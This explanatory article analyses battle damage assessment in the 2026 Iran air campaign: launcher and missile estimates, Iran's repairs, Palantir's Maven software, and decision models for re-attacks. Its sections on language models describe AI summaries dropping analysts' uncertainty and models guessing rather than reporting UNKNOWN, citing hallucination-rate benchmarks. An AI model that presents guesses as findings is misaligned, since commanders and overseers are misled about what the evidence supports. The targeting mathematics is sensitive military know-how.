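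A buried launcher has lost all its function with little or no physical damage, and its recuperation time is however long the enemy needs to dig it out. The Israeli count suits an officer planning tonight's air defence, while the American count suits a government deciding whether it can accept a month-long ceasefire. A staff could serve both by reporting each group with a recuperation time, for example "100 usable now, 100 more within two to six weeks".

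American planners had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so they often sealed tunnel entrances instead of trying to destroy the whole site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Annika Ganzeveld of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told CNN that the two air forces also attacked bulldozers and other digging equipment. This made sense because a sealed entrance stays closed only until someone digs it out. The ceasefire then gave Iran weeks to dig without interruption.

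The May figure for underground sites needs similar care. "Partially or fully operational" can include a base with one open entrance out of five as well as one that works normally. Along the Strait of Hormuz, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites. At some it could fire from launch pads on the site, while at others it could only use mobile launchers to move missiles elsewhere. Because it combines these different levels of function, the 90 percent figure measures access more than firepower.

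### What remained in dispute

Definitions do not fully explain why the American estimate of surviving launchers rose from about half to about 70 percent between early April and May. According to Raw Story's account of the CNN report, part of the rise came from launchers dug out during the ceasefire. But digging them out could not have raised the estimate if the April figure already included every buried launcher. For a prewar total of 400 launchers, the rise is from about 200 to about 280. Some of the extra 80 may have been buried launchers that analysts had wrongly counted as destroyed. Iran may also have repaired some, or analysts may have changed their estimate of the prewar total. The public reports don't contain enough information to tell which of these happened, and CNN said only that the April count "may" include inaccessible launchers.

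The reported figures are also uncertain because they don't separate real launchers from decoys like those that misled NATO in Kosovo. If one in five of the 200 launchers counted as destroyed had been a decoy, 240 real ones would have survived, or 60 percent instead of 50. Launchers that fire and move are hard to track, so crews may also have attacked places that launchers had already left.

The stock of missiles was even harder to estimate. Particle.news' *U.S. Intel*, an automated news digest, puts the pre-war stock at between 1,500 and 3,000, and cites Reuters as reporting that Washington could confirm the destruction of only about a third. Some of the rest belonged under UNKNOWN, so the remaining two thirds cannot all be counted as surviving. Seventy percent of a stock that size could be anything from 1,050 to 2,100 missiles.

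Officials rejected the reports. Parnell called CNN's account "completely wrong" and said the military was far ahead of schedule. Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson, cited the 90 percent fall in launches and said two thirds of Iran's production facilities were damaged or destroyed. When the New York Times asked about the later assessments, another White House spokesperson, Olivia Wales, said anyone who thought Iran had "reconstituted its military" was "either delusional or a mouthpiece" for the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel armed force. Joel Valdez, the acting Pentagon press secretary, attacked the newspaper's coverage of the war.

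None of these replies, as the two articles print them, includes a different count of surviving launchers. Kelly's figures are about launches and factories, and could be true even if every launcher had survived. Wales denied that Iran had rebuilt its forces, but the assessments were mostly about weapons that had survived and sites that Iran had reopened.

The intelligence figures reached the public through anonymous sources, who may have passed on the parts that suited them, and outsiders can't read the assessments. On-the-record testimony partly supports the figures. Adams told Congress that Iran "retains thousands of missiles and one-way attack" drones. Adams counted missiles and drones together, so the statement would be true of an arsenal with a few hundred missiles and several thousand drones, but not of an empty one. Trump had told CBS News on 9 March that Iran's missiles were "down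 to a scatter".

Hegseth was wrong when he said on 8 April that the campaign had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". By November Iran was still hitting American bases and radars in the Gulf with missiles and drones, and the United States had moved some equipment to Israel for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*.

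The reported reasons for the gap between claims and results are tunnels, scarce bombs and time to dig. There is no public evidence that the AI software used in the campaign caused any of the gap.

### Quick repairs and a ruined industry

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran was repairing its missile bases faster than anticipated. The report quoted Ran Kochav, a former head of Israel's air defences, as saying of the Iranians, "They refilled their stockpiles" (Jerusalem Post, *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*). Anadolu Agency's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) describes satellite images of swift reconstruction at underground bases, bridges, ports and production facilities.

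Three months later, a study of satellite images by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, found much less progress at the factories. *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure After Epic Fury*, by Lair, Hosford and colleagues, examined Parchin, Khojir and Shahroud, the largest known sites for making ballistic missiles. None of the rocket propellant plants there was working. Rubble still covered much of the ground, and many buildings needed complete reconstruction.

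The reports are mostly consistent because different parts of the missile force recover at different speeds. A crew with bulldozers can reopen a tunnel, perhaps within days. A propellant plant needs new buildings, casting pits and planetary mixers, which are large, hard-to-replace machines that blend the fuel.

In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026), a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, makes a related distinction between assembling missiles and manufacturing them. Lamson thinks Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from finished parts stored before the war, but would have to rebuild the industry to make new parts or develop better missiles.

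This explains much of the dispute over whether Iran can still "produce" missiles. Many American and Israeli officials have said that it can't, while Iranian officials say that production never stopped. Lamson suspects that the Iranian claim is mostly bluster and reflects assembly at best. If Iran had parts for 600 missiles and assembled 50 a month, losing its factories would not reduce deliveries for a year. An analyst who counted only finished missiles during that year would wrongly conclude that the strikes on industry had failed.

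According to Lamson, strikes between 2024 and 2026 targeted more than 40 sites in the ballistic missile industry, almost 20 in the cruise missile industry and more than 20 in the drone industry, along with dozens of supporting sites. The attackers concentrated on bottlenecks such as propulsion, guidance and final assembly. They also hit universities, and factories for carbon fibre, steel and aluminium.

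The White House said in April that more than 85 percent of the defence-industrial base had been destroyed. That percentage means little unless we know whether it refers to sites, buildings or output. Destroying 85 percent of the buildings might stop all production if the mixers were inside, or very little of it if Iran had moved them first. The images from October support the broader claim of severe damage at the biggest sites.

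### What software and images can add

Lair and colleagues did not rely on machine learning, but software could repeat much of their work at hundreds of sites whenever a satellite passes. A program could mark fixed zones at each site, such as a tunnel mouth, a crater and a car park, then count vehicles, measure the area of rubble and detect new roofs or piles of excavated rock in each zone. Comparing every new value with its usual pre-war range would show when repairs began and how quickly they were progressing.

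Such a record can support a rough recovery estimate. If crews have cleared 4 of 20 ruined buildings in 100 days, clearing the other 16 at the same pace would take another 400 days. The pace could soon change, for example if the government sent more bulldozers to the site, but the estimate is at least based on observed progress.

The analysts' findings also show how such a program could mislead. The construction they saw at Parchin was to repair damage from the June 2025 war, not the recent one. Software that detected new building work would report that the plant was recovering, even though the newer damage that kept it closed had not been repaired.

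Shahid Boroujerdi is a tunnel complex near Parchin. After the ceasefire, Iranian crews quickly rebuilt its utility building and filled the craters with dirt. Canisters 5 to 13 metres long then appeared outside. Lair and colleagues think the site may now have a role in making or assembling missiles. A program could find and measure the canisters, but an image can't show whether they contain missiles.

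Lack of activity is harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Iran was assembling missiles underground at Khojir. Lair and colleagues doubted the report because they found so little activity around the only significant underground facility they knew of there. The strength of this evidence depends on how often activity would have been visible if the site were in use. If trucks were in the open a quarter of the time, eight images taken at random moments would have a 10 percent chance (0.75 to the power of 8) of all missing them, so eight empty images would be fairly good evidence that the site was idle. But if the crews knew when satellites passed and worked in between, even 80 empty images would not be evidence that it was idle. Lair and colleagues also acknowledge that Khojir may have another underground facility that they did not find.

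The largest gap in the assessment is the condition of equipment indoors. After the June 2025 war, Iran appeared to repair most of the external damage at Shahroud within four or five months, but Lair and colleagues could not tell what state the mixers were in. They estimate that any one of the three sites could be working again within a year if Iran's leaders gave it priority and could obtain the specialised equipment. Satellite images can't show whether either condition has been met. Adams, in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, notes that Chinese companies have supplied Iran with chemicals and industrial goods that have possible military uses. A customs record or an intercepted order might therefore reveal more about the recovery time than additional satellite images.

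By November, American intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Hindustan Times, and Israeli officials said more than 1,500. US officials said production was slower than before the war and relied largely on stored components. They also struggled to tell how many missiles were ready to launch and how many were in storage. Lamson, who used to make such estimates for the government, said confidence in them can be extremely low even with all the classified information.

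The new range does not show whether the stock had grown. The May figures implied 1,050 to 2,100 missiles, so Iran could since have gained as many as 1,450 or lost as many as 600. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said that even 1,500 missiles would mean Iran had replenished more than half of its pre-war stock. The proportion may be right, but "replenished" is an overstatement because many of those missiles may have survived.

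### Results against the stated objectives

US doctrine uses ACHIEVED, NOT ACHIEVED and UNKNOWN for attacks on single targets. Applied loosely to Parnell's four objectives, they give a mixed result:

| Objective | Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missile arsenal | At least 1,500 missiles in November | NOT ACHIEVED |
| Annihilate its navy | More than 155 vessels damaged or destroyed by April, but the Revolutionary Guard's separate navy kept about half its capability | ACHIEVED for the regular navy at most |
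| Destroy its allied militias | Iraqi militias made hundreds of attacks on US forces during the war, and Hezbollah kept fighting Israel | NOT ACHIEVED by April |
| Ensure that Iran can never obtain a nuclear weapon | Heavy damage, with a stated intention to rebuild | UNKNOWN |

The last objective could not have been rated ACHIEVED, because no observation can establish that something will never happen. If the commander had asked for a three-year delay, analysts could at least have tried to estimate whether the strikes had achieved it.

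The entry for the navy depends on which fleet the objective meant. Ganzeveld told CNN that when the United States announced that vessels had been destroyed, it was often unclear which navy they belonged to. The Revolutionary Guard's navy is the one that mostly harasses ships in the Strait of Hormuz. One of CNN's sources said that force still had hundreds, if not thousands, of small boats and unmanned vessels.

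The strait also shows how much a target-system assessment can leave out. According to The Washington Times, Adams judged that Iran had "almost certainly" moved from trying to survive to deterring further strikes and extracting concessions, mainly through control of the strait. Iran could control the strait without its long-range missiles, using small boats, drones and coastal cruise missiles. A large share of the cruise missiles had survived because the air campaign had concentrated on weapons that could reach America's allies.

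Reuters reported that on 18 March Gabbard described Iran's government as "intact but largely degraded" and expected it to need years to rebuild its missiles and drones. Two weeks later, US officials privately admitted that they could not promise to reopen the strait before the war ended. Iran announced on 17 April that it was opening the strait to international shipping, but in May nearly all oil tanker traffic through it was still halted.

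## How software presents the assessment to a commander

A US commander may now see a damage assessment only as a symbol on a map or a line in a one-page brief. Both can come from Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. US forces used the software to strike many targets quickly in Iran. All US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

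### From sensor to screen

Take an enemy missile launcher parked beside a hangar. CSIS and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe the steps between the first sighting and the check on a strike:

1. Data feeds: a drone films the launcher. Its video enters Maven along with satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.
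2. Labels: a computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video and puts a yellow box around it.
3. Validation: an analyst checks the label and accepts or corrects it.
4. Shared map: the launcher appears at its coordinates, together with friendly forces and other detections. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places.
5. Strike options: an officer selects the launcher, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons. The officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike.
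6. Monitoring: the officer watches the effects through the same feeds, and analysts examine the damage. Maven can store their assessments.

Validation can catch errors. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. An analyst can easily see that a yellow box surrounds a lorry instead of a launcher, but it is much harder to see that a hangar labelled "destroyed" still has a working repair shop inside.

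To show one symbol per object, software has to decide which detections show the same object. A common method compares the distance between two detections with their likely position errors. If a drone and a satellite each locate a vehicle with a typical error of 20 metres, the gap between their positions has a typical error of about 28 metres (the square root of 20² + 20²). Two detections 40 metres apart could therefore easily be the same vehicle, and the software would probably merge them. If they were two launchers and a bomb destroyed one, the map might show one destroyed launcher and omit the surviving one. Neither account describes the rule Maven uses.

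One busy sensor can also distort the map. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that it can flood the data from an area, so that people and software give it too much weight.

Maven can also restrict data according to a user's role or security clearance, which lets the United States share a map with allies. An allied officer might then see the symbol for a destroyed hangar but not the secret image it is based on. That protects the sensor, but the officer has to take the finding on trust.

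### The reported gains in speed and staffing

Most of the figures for Maven's benefits come from people who run or sell it. Besides the sources above, the table draws on DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* and Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) supplied Maven's computer vision.

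| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war | Probasco | Army exercises |
| Computer vision makes targeting ten times faster, and language models add a fivefold gain | An anonymous NGA official, quoted by Manson | Official's statement, via CSIS |
| Satellite images arrive with targets marked in minutes instead of hours | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | Official's statement, via Defense One |
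| AI turns work of hours or days into seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | Official's statement that names no system, via DefenseScoop |
| Analysts sorted 40 percent more imagery in a year | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as head of the NGA | Official's statement, via Defense Daily |
| The number of users has doubled every six months for over two years | Palantir | Vendor's statement, via CSIS |

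The staffing comparison is the most informative because it at least involves two working groups. But one group was fighting a war while the other was practising, and Probasco doesn't explain how their performance was measured. CSIS repeats the comparison, which adds no independent support.

Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

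The 40 percent figure is also ambiguous. If the same analysts worked the same hours, they spent about 29 percent less time on each image. The software may have saved them from searching empty desert, or they may have looked less carefully.

None of these figures measures how often an assessment was right. Faster targeting also does not necessarily mean less harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of the technology in Somalia reduced harm.

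### What is public about automated damage assessment

Maven helps people assess damage, but it is unclear whether Maven itself also grades the damage. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists strike damage assessment among Maven's three core functions and says this function is older than any language model. It also quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to assess battle damage in Iran faster than was previously possible.

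"Assess" here could mean that an officer watches live video, that a program finds the right images for an analyst, or that a classifier labels the hangar "destroyed". CSIS and Probasco describe only software that shows the effects, stores assessments and passes work back to analysts. Palantir's own list of six basic capabilities, which CSIS reproduces, includes computer-vision detections and target management but not damage assessment. The list isn't exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence that the software doesn't assess damage itself.

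The Pentagon has at least been interested in automation. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022) answered an inquiry to a US defence information centre about research that could help automate physical damage assessment. The inquiry had no stated link to Maven, and developers have had four years since to build such a tool.

The public accounts leave out most of what a commander would need to know about such a tool:

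- whether a classifier in Maven assigns damage labels at all, and whether they cover function as well as physical damage;
- its false-positive rate for each type of target;
- whether an analyst has to approve each label;
- whether the map distinguishes CONFIRMED from POSSIBLE.

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also found it unclear how, and how much, US forces were using Maven there. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew what the software misses could stage or hide damage. But nobody outside can then judge whether the assessments are reliable.

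### What language models add

Palantir connected Maven to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. In February 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users had seen newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

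Other sources contradict his timing. Several people told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. So Maven now appears to use models from OpenAI and xAI, though neither report names the versions.

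CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software to remove it. Even if someone had carefully tested how well Claude summarised damage reports, the results would not apply to its replacement.

Language models let an officer ask Maven questions in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that they can also look for patterns in thousands of detections. Palantir's Maven Threads tool analyses documents that users upload. One BBC source, to whom Palantir had demonstrated Maven earlier in the year, said officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

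Accounts differ on how much the models influence targeting. Defense One reports that Claude did not recommend targets directly and mainly worked as an interface to other programs. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the combined system can generate and rank target lists, and that after an attack it can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Klare gives no source for the step from damage reports to new lists, so it is best treated as a single unconfirmed account.

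An interface can still cause errors. A language model would typically answer a question by turning it into a database search and then putting the results into words. Suppose Maven holds entries for 40 struck sites: 22 destroyed, 8 not destroyed and 10 UNKNOWN. If an officer asks which sites still need attention and the model searches for "not destroyed", it finds 8. If the officer asks how many are left and the model subtracts 22 from 40, it answers 18. Both answers would look normal on the screen, but the first omits the 10 unknown sites and the second counts them as surviving.

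### How doubt disappears from a summary

An assessment can also lose its doubt and its source without anyone making an obvious mistake. In this invented example, an analyst has a single radar image of the third hangar at an air base:

| Where the finding appears | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Analyst's entry | Hangar 3: destroyed, POSSIBLE (40 percent); one radar image, 06:10; no optical image because of cloud |
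| Target list | Hangar 3: destroyed, POSSIBLE |
| Map | A "destroyed" symbol on Hangar 3 |
| Language model's summary of the base | The overnight strike destroyed Hangar 3 |
| One-page brief | The strike destroyed all three hangars |

The target list has no column for the image, the map symbol has no room for a probability, and leaving out the analyst's uncertainty makes the summary shorter. The commander therefore reads that all three hangars were destroyed, although the analyst gave one of them only a 40 percent chance of having been destroyed. Even if the other two each have a 95 percent chance and the three findings are independent, the chance that all three were destroyed is only 36 percent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40).

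A tired staff officer could write the same brief, but a language model could write hundreds of such lines before anyone checks one against its source.

Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that shows the evidence behind the number. Software could state that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators, instead of reporting a "90% chance of an uprising". For the hangar, it might read: "Radar shows a change. Of 20 earlier buildings with a similar change, inspectors found 8 destroyed." This takes more space, but the commander can see that the estimate comes from 20 buildings and that nobody has yet inspected this one.

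### Guessing when the answer is UNKNOWN

A language model may also supply a finding where the reports contain none. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a related tendency with AA-Omniscience, a quiz of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in which a model can either answer or admit that it doesn't know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the firm's "hallucination rate" as how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance, out of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

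In 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, got about 41 percent wrong and declined about 6 percent. Its hallucination rate was 88 percent because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers.

The Decoder gives both figures for two of its rivals at the time:

| Model (2025) | Developer | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
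|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 53% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | OpenAI | 39% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 39% | 64% |

GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but Grok 4 guessed less often on the rest. A buyer therefore has to check how often a model guesses separately from how much it knows. All three models have since had successors, whose rates may differ.

In damage assessment, UNKNOWN is sometimes the correct finding. Suppose the evidence can't show whether the strike worked at 30 of 100 struck sites. A model that guessed on 88 percent of those 30 would produce about 26 unsupported findings, while one that guessed on 64 percent would produce about 19. Some would happen to be true, but the commander would still be wrong to think that evidence supported them.

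These are general tests of public models, not of Maven, and the rates may not apply to it. The quiz tests a model's recall, whereas a model in Maven can work from reports the software supplies, which should reduce guessing. Palantir could also block any summary that changes an UNKNOWN entry. But damage reports can be incomplete or contradict each other, and an officer who asks "Is it destroyed?" invites a yes or a no. Only a test with real damage reports, including many that don't contain the answer, would show how often Maven's models guess.

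### How a wrong report affects the next target list

If software builds new target lists from damage reports, as Klare describes, an uncorrected error in a report can affect the next attack. When a report wrongly lists a target as intact, aircraft go back, and the new images give analysts another chance to notice the mistake. A target wrongly listed as destroyed drops off the list, and because nobody has much reason to photograph it again, the mistake can last until the enemy uses whatever survived.

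The weapon and classifier from the earlier example (75 percent of strikes succeed; 90 percent of destroyed targets and 20 percent of intact ones are reported as destroyed) show how this builds up. Suppose the staff starts with 1,000 targets, attacks everything still on the list in each round, and corrects nothing:

| Round | Targets attacked | Of these, already destroyed | Left on the list afterwards | Intact but off the list |
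|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 275 | 50 |
| 2 | 275 | 75 | 63 | 60 |
| 3 | 63 | 23 | 13 | 62 |

After three rounds, the screen shows 987 of 1,000 targets destroyed, but the true number is 930. Crews have flown about 98 attacks against targets that were already destroyed, while 62 of the 70 intact targets are missing from the list of remaining targets. A commander who sees that list shrink from 1,000 to 13 would naturally think the work was almost done.

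The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent from round to round. But a bunker with one small entry hole might look intact every time, so crews could attack it repeatedly.

Wrong reports can also distort the staff's estimate of how effective its own weapons are. Against the hardened targets in the earlier example, the weapon succeeds 30 percent of the time, but the same classifier would report 41 percent as destroyed (27 percent correctly and 14 percent wrongly). If planners took 41 percent as the weapon's success rate, they would be counting the classifier's errors as successes, and they would put the chance that the next target reported destroyed really was destroyed at 76 percent instead of 66.

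Errors can remain in military databases for years. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence was built between them at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and the mistake was about the building's use rather than damage from an earlier strike. But a wrong damage entry could reach a target list in the same way if nobody checks it against a recent image.

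## Deciding whether to strike again, stop or commit ground forces

Bombing a target that no longer works wastes a weapon and risks a crew, while leaving a working target alone can lead to deaths elsewhere. A staff deciding whether to strike again therefore has to consider the harm from each mistake as well as the likelihood that the target is destroyed. A commander about to send in ground forces has a harder problem, because the decision may depend on one figure for a whole army, and modest error rates can make that figure very inaccurate. Just before the ground offensive in the 1991 Gulf War, three American organisations put Iraq's tank losses at 39, 16 and 12 percent.

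### The re-attack recommendation

A plain yes or no is rarely enough. Useful advice also covers when to strike and with what:

| Advice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Strike again now | The target probably still works and could soon do harm |
| Strike again with another weapon or aim point | The bombs landed where planned but didn't break through |
| Strike again later | The target is out of action, but the enemy will repair it before the operation ends |
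| Look again first | A better image could change the decision, and waiting is cheap |
| Stop | The effect the commander wanted already exists, or another strike would cost more than it is worth |

Commanders often have good reasons not to strike again even if the target survived. Defenders may be more alert the second time. The right bombs may be scarce, as American bunker-busters were in Iran, and an aircraft that returns to one target can't attack another. The staff also needs a new estimate of civilian harm, because rescuers and relatives may have gathered at a site that was empty during the first attack.

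Intelligence and operations staff make a joint recommendation, but the commander decides and so should hear about any disagreement between them. Intelligence may be right that a radar still works while operations is right that the flight to attack it again is too dangerous. Software can sort targets by how likely they are to have survived, but it can't rank re-attacks sensibly until someone has entered how much harm each surviving target could do.

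### When a second strike is worth its cost

Suppose a second strike costs C, leaving a working target alone costs L, and the target has been destroyed with probability p. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Striking again costs C, assuming that the second strike is certain to succeed. Striking again is cheaper when C < (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

p < 1 − C/L

Only the ratio of C to L matters, so the staff can set both values by asking the commander how many strikes it would be worth using to destroy a working missile launcher. If the answer is five, then C = 1 and L = 5, and the staff should strike again whenever the probability that the launcher has already been destroyed is below 80 percent.

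With the weapon from the earlier examples, that probability is 75 percent before anyone examines an image. The expected loss is 1.00 from striking again and 1.25 from stopping, so without an image the staff should strike again.

Now suppose the staff first runs the earlier classifier, which reports 90 percent of destroyed targets and 20 percent of the others as destroyed. For 1,000 targets, the results are:

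| Report | Targets | Chance of destruction | Best action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Destroyed" | 725 | 93% | Stop; 50 targets still work | 50 × 5 = 250 |
| "Not destroyed" | 275 | 27% | Strike again | 275 × 1 = 275 |

The total is 525, or 0.525 per target instead of 1.00. The look therefore saves 0.475 per target, nearly half the cost of a strike. The staff should take it only if its own cost, plus any harm a surviving target does while they wait for the image, is no more than that. A perfect look would lower the total to 0.25 per target, because crews would return only to the 250 survivors.

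Waiting for an image has no value if the staff would do the same thing whatever it showed. Suppose the loss from a surviving launcher, L, were 50 instead of 5. The threshold for stopping would rise to a 98 percent probability that the launcher is destroyed, and even a "destroyed" report raises that probability only to 93 percent. The staff should therefore strike again whatever the report, and waiting for the image would give the launcher time to leave. With C at 1, this classifier's report can change the decision only if L is between about 1.4 and 14.5.

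The assumption that the second strike succeeds also matters. If it succeeds with probability s, the threshold becomes 1 − C/(sL). The table uses the two success rates from the earlier examples, with L still at 5, and considers only one further strike:

| | Ordinary target (s = 75%) | Hardened target (s = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold if the second strike is certain to succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Threshold at the weapon's usual success rate | 73% | 33% |
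| Chance of destruction after a "destroyed" report | 93% | 66% |

After a "destroyed" report on an ordinary target, the staff should stop, whether their next weapon is sure to work or is the same as the first. If the target is hardened, they should strike again with a weapon that is sure to work, but stop if they only have the same weapon. There is about a 34 percent chance that the hardened target survived, and the same weapon would destroy it less than a third of the time, so a second strike with it would save about 0.5 on average and use up 1.

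A poorly calibrated score can reverse the decision without anyone noticing. If a program gives a 93 percent chance that a strike succeeded when the true chance is 75 percent, a staff that requires 80 percent before stopping will stop when it should strike again.

### Shoot-look-shoot models

Operations researchers call longer sequences of strikes and looks "shoot-look-shoot" and have studied them. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) starts with a weapon that destroys its target 90 percent of the time. Firing twice at every target destroys 99 percent of them. Firing once, looking, and firing again only if the target survived also destroys 99 percent, but uses an average of 1.1 shots per target instead of 2.

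The saving depends on reliable damage assessment between shots. With the classifier above, the average would be 1.17 shots, still a large saving, but the share of targets that survive would rise from 1 percent to 2.8 percent, mostly because crews would not strike again at survivors that the classifier reported as destroyed.

Looks cost something too, and the best order of shots and looks can be surprising. In one of Glazebrook and Washburn's examples, a surviving target costs 64 and a perfect look costs 8. An expensive shot costs 8 and works half the time, and a cheap one costs 3 and works a fifth of the time. Their costs lead to these choices:

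| Chance that the target still works | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Under 23% | Stop |
| 23–26% | Fire one cheap shot, then stop |
| 26–47% | Look |
| 47–54% | Fire one cheap shot, then look |
| 54–90% | Fire two expensive shots, then stop |
| Over 90% | Fire one of each, then look |

If a look finds the target still working, the shooter follows the last row again. Few staffs would guess that they should put off firing and look instead when the chance that the target survived rises from 25 to 30 percent. A rule such as "strike everything above 25 percent" would get this wrong because it leaves out looking.

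Damage reports with errors are harder to handle. Manor and Kress (1997), whose model Glazebrook and Washburn review, assumed that the shooter sometimes gets confirmation of a kill and otherwise learns nothing, which roughly fits a missile that sends back video through a fibre-optic cable. They proved that a "greedy" shooter, who always picks the target with the largest immediate gain, destroys the most targets on average. If all the targets are alike, that means firing at whichever target has received the fewest shots among those not confirmed killed. Switching targets this often takes time, so later work looked for rules that require less switching and perform almost as well.

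Glazebrook and Washburn extended the proof to reports that can wrongly suggest either that a target was destroyed or that it survived. A report can be a label, a temperature or a score for how closely the target still looks as it did before the strike. After each report, the shooter updates the target's chance of survival with Bayes' rule. Suppose the targets are equally valuable, the shots are identical and the shooter fires one at a time. The shooter then destroys the most targets on average by always firing at the one most likely to have survived, and planning several shots ahead brings no further gain.

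One limit of the result that matters to a staff is that it concerns the average number of targets destroyed. Suppose a greedy shooter has two shots that each succeed half the time, and faces one target that is certainly working and another that very probably isn't. The shooter fires both shots at the first target. That gives the best average but no chance of destroying both targets, which a commander might need before sending ships through a strait.

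The proof also fails when weapons differ. Suppose weapon A always destroys target 1 and destroys target 2 nine times in ten, while weapon B destroys target 1 nine times in ten and can't harm target 2. A greedy shooter uses A on target 1, which leaves only a target that B can't harm, and so destroys one target. Firing B at target 1 first, then using A on target 2 if B succeeds or on target 1 if it fails, destroys 1.81 targets on average. Glazebrook and Washburn know of no efficient way to find the best plan when targets or weapons differ and the reports contain errors.

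For image classifiers, the most doubtful assumption is that errors in successive reports are independent. Suppose crews strike a bunker three times with the 75 percent weapon, and the classifier outputs "not destroyed" after each strike. Bayes' rule then puts the chance that the bunker survived at 73 percent after the first report, 64 percent after the second and 60 percent after the third. However many more strikes are followed by the same report, the chance never falls below 57 percent, so a program that uses this calculation could keep sending aircraft back. But if the entry holes are too small for the classifier to detect, its reports contain no information, and the chance that the bunker survived three strikes is only 2 percent. After two "not destroyed" reports, it makes more sense to check the bunker with a different sensor than to strike it again.

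Washburn and Kress (2009) point out in *Shooting with Feedback* that looking between shots can also reveal something about the weapon. If three bombs in a row land short, correcting the aim will probably help more than dropping a fourth.

### How small errors add up across an army

Before a ground offensive, a commander may ask for a single figure, such as the share of the enemy's vehicles that air attacks have destroyed. Suppose the enemy has 1,000 vehicles and the commander wants half of them destroyed before the troops move. Air attacks have destroyed 400. The software detects 90 percent of those and wrongly reports 25 percent of the other 600 as destroyed:

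- correct reports: 0.90 × 400 = 360
- false reports: 0.25 × 600 = 150
- total: 510

The screen shows 51 percent, and the attack appears ready to begin although 600 vehicles still work.

The staff can correct the total if it knows both error rates. The reported share is the detection rate times the true share, plus the false-positive rate times the rest. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

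In this case, the formula gives (0.51 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.40, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula corrects only the total and can't be used to tell which 150 reports are false.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used to make it. Suppose the staff estimated the false-positive rate by checking 40 intact vehicles and finding ten reported as destroyed. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 14 to 40 percent, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 49 down to 22 percent. The staff could say that the true share is probably under half, but not how far under.

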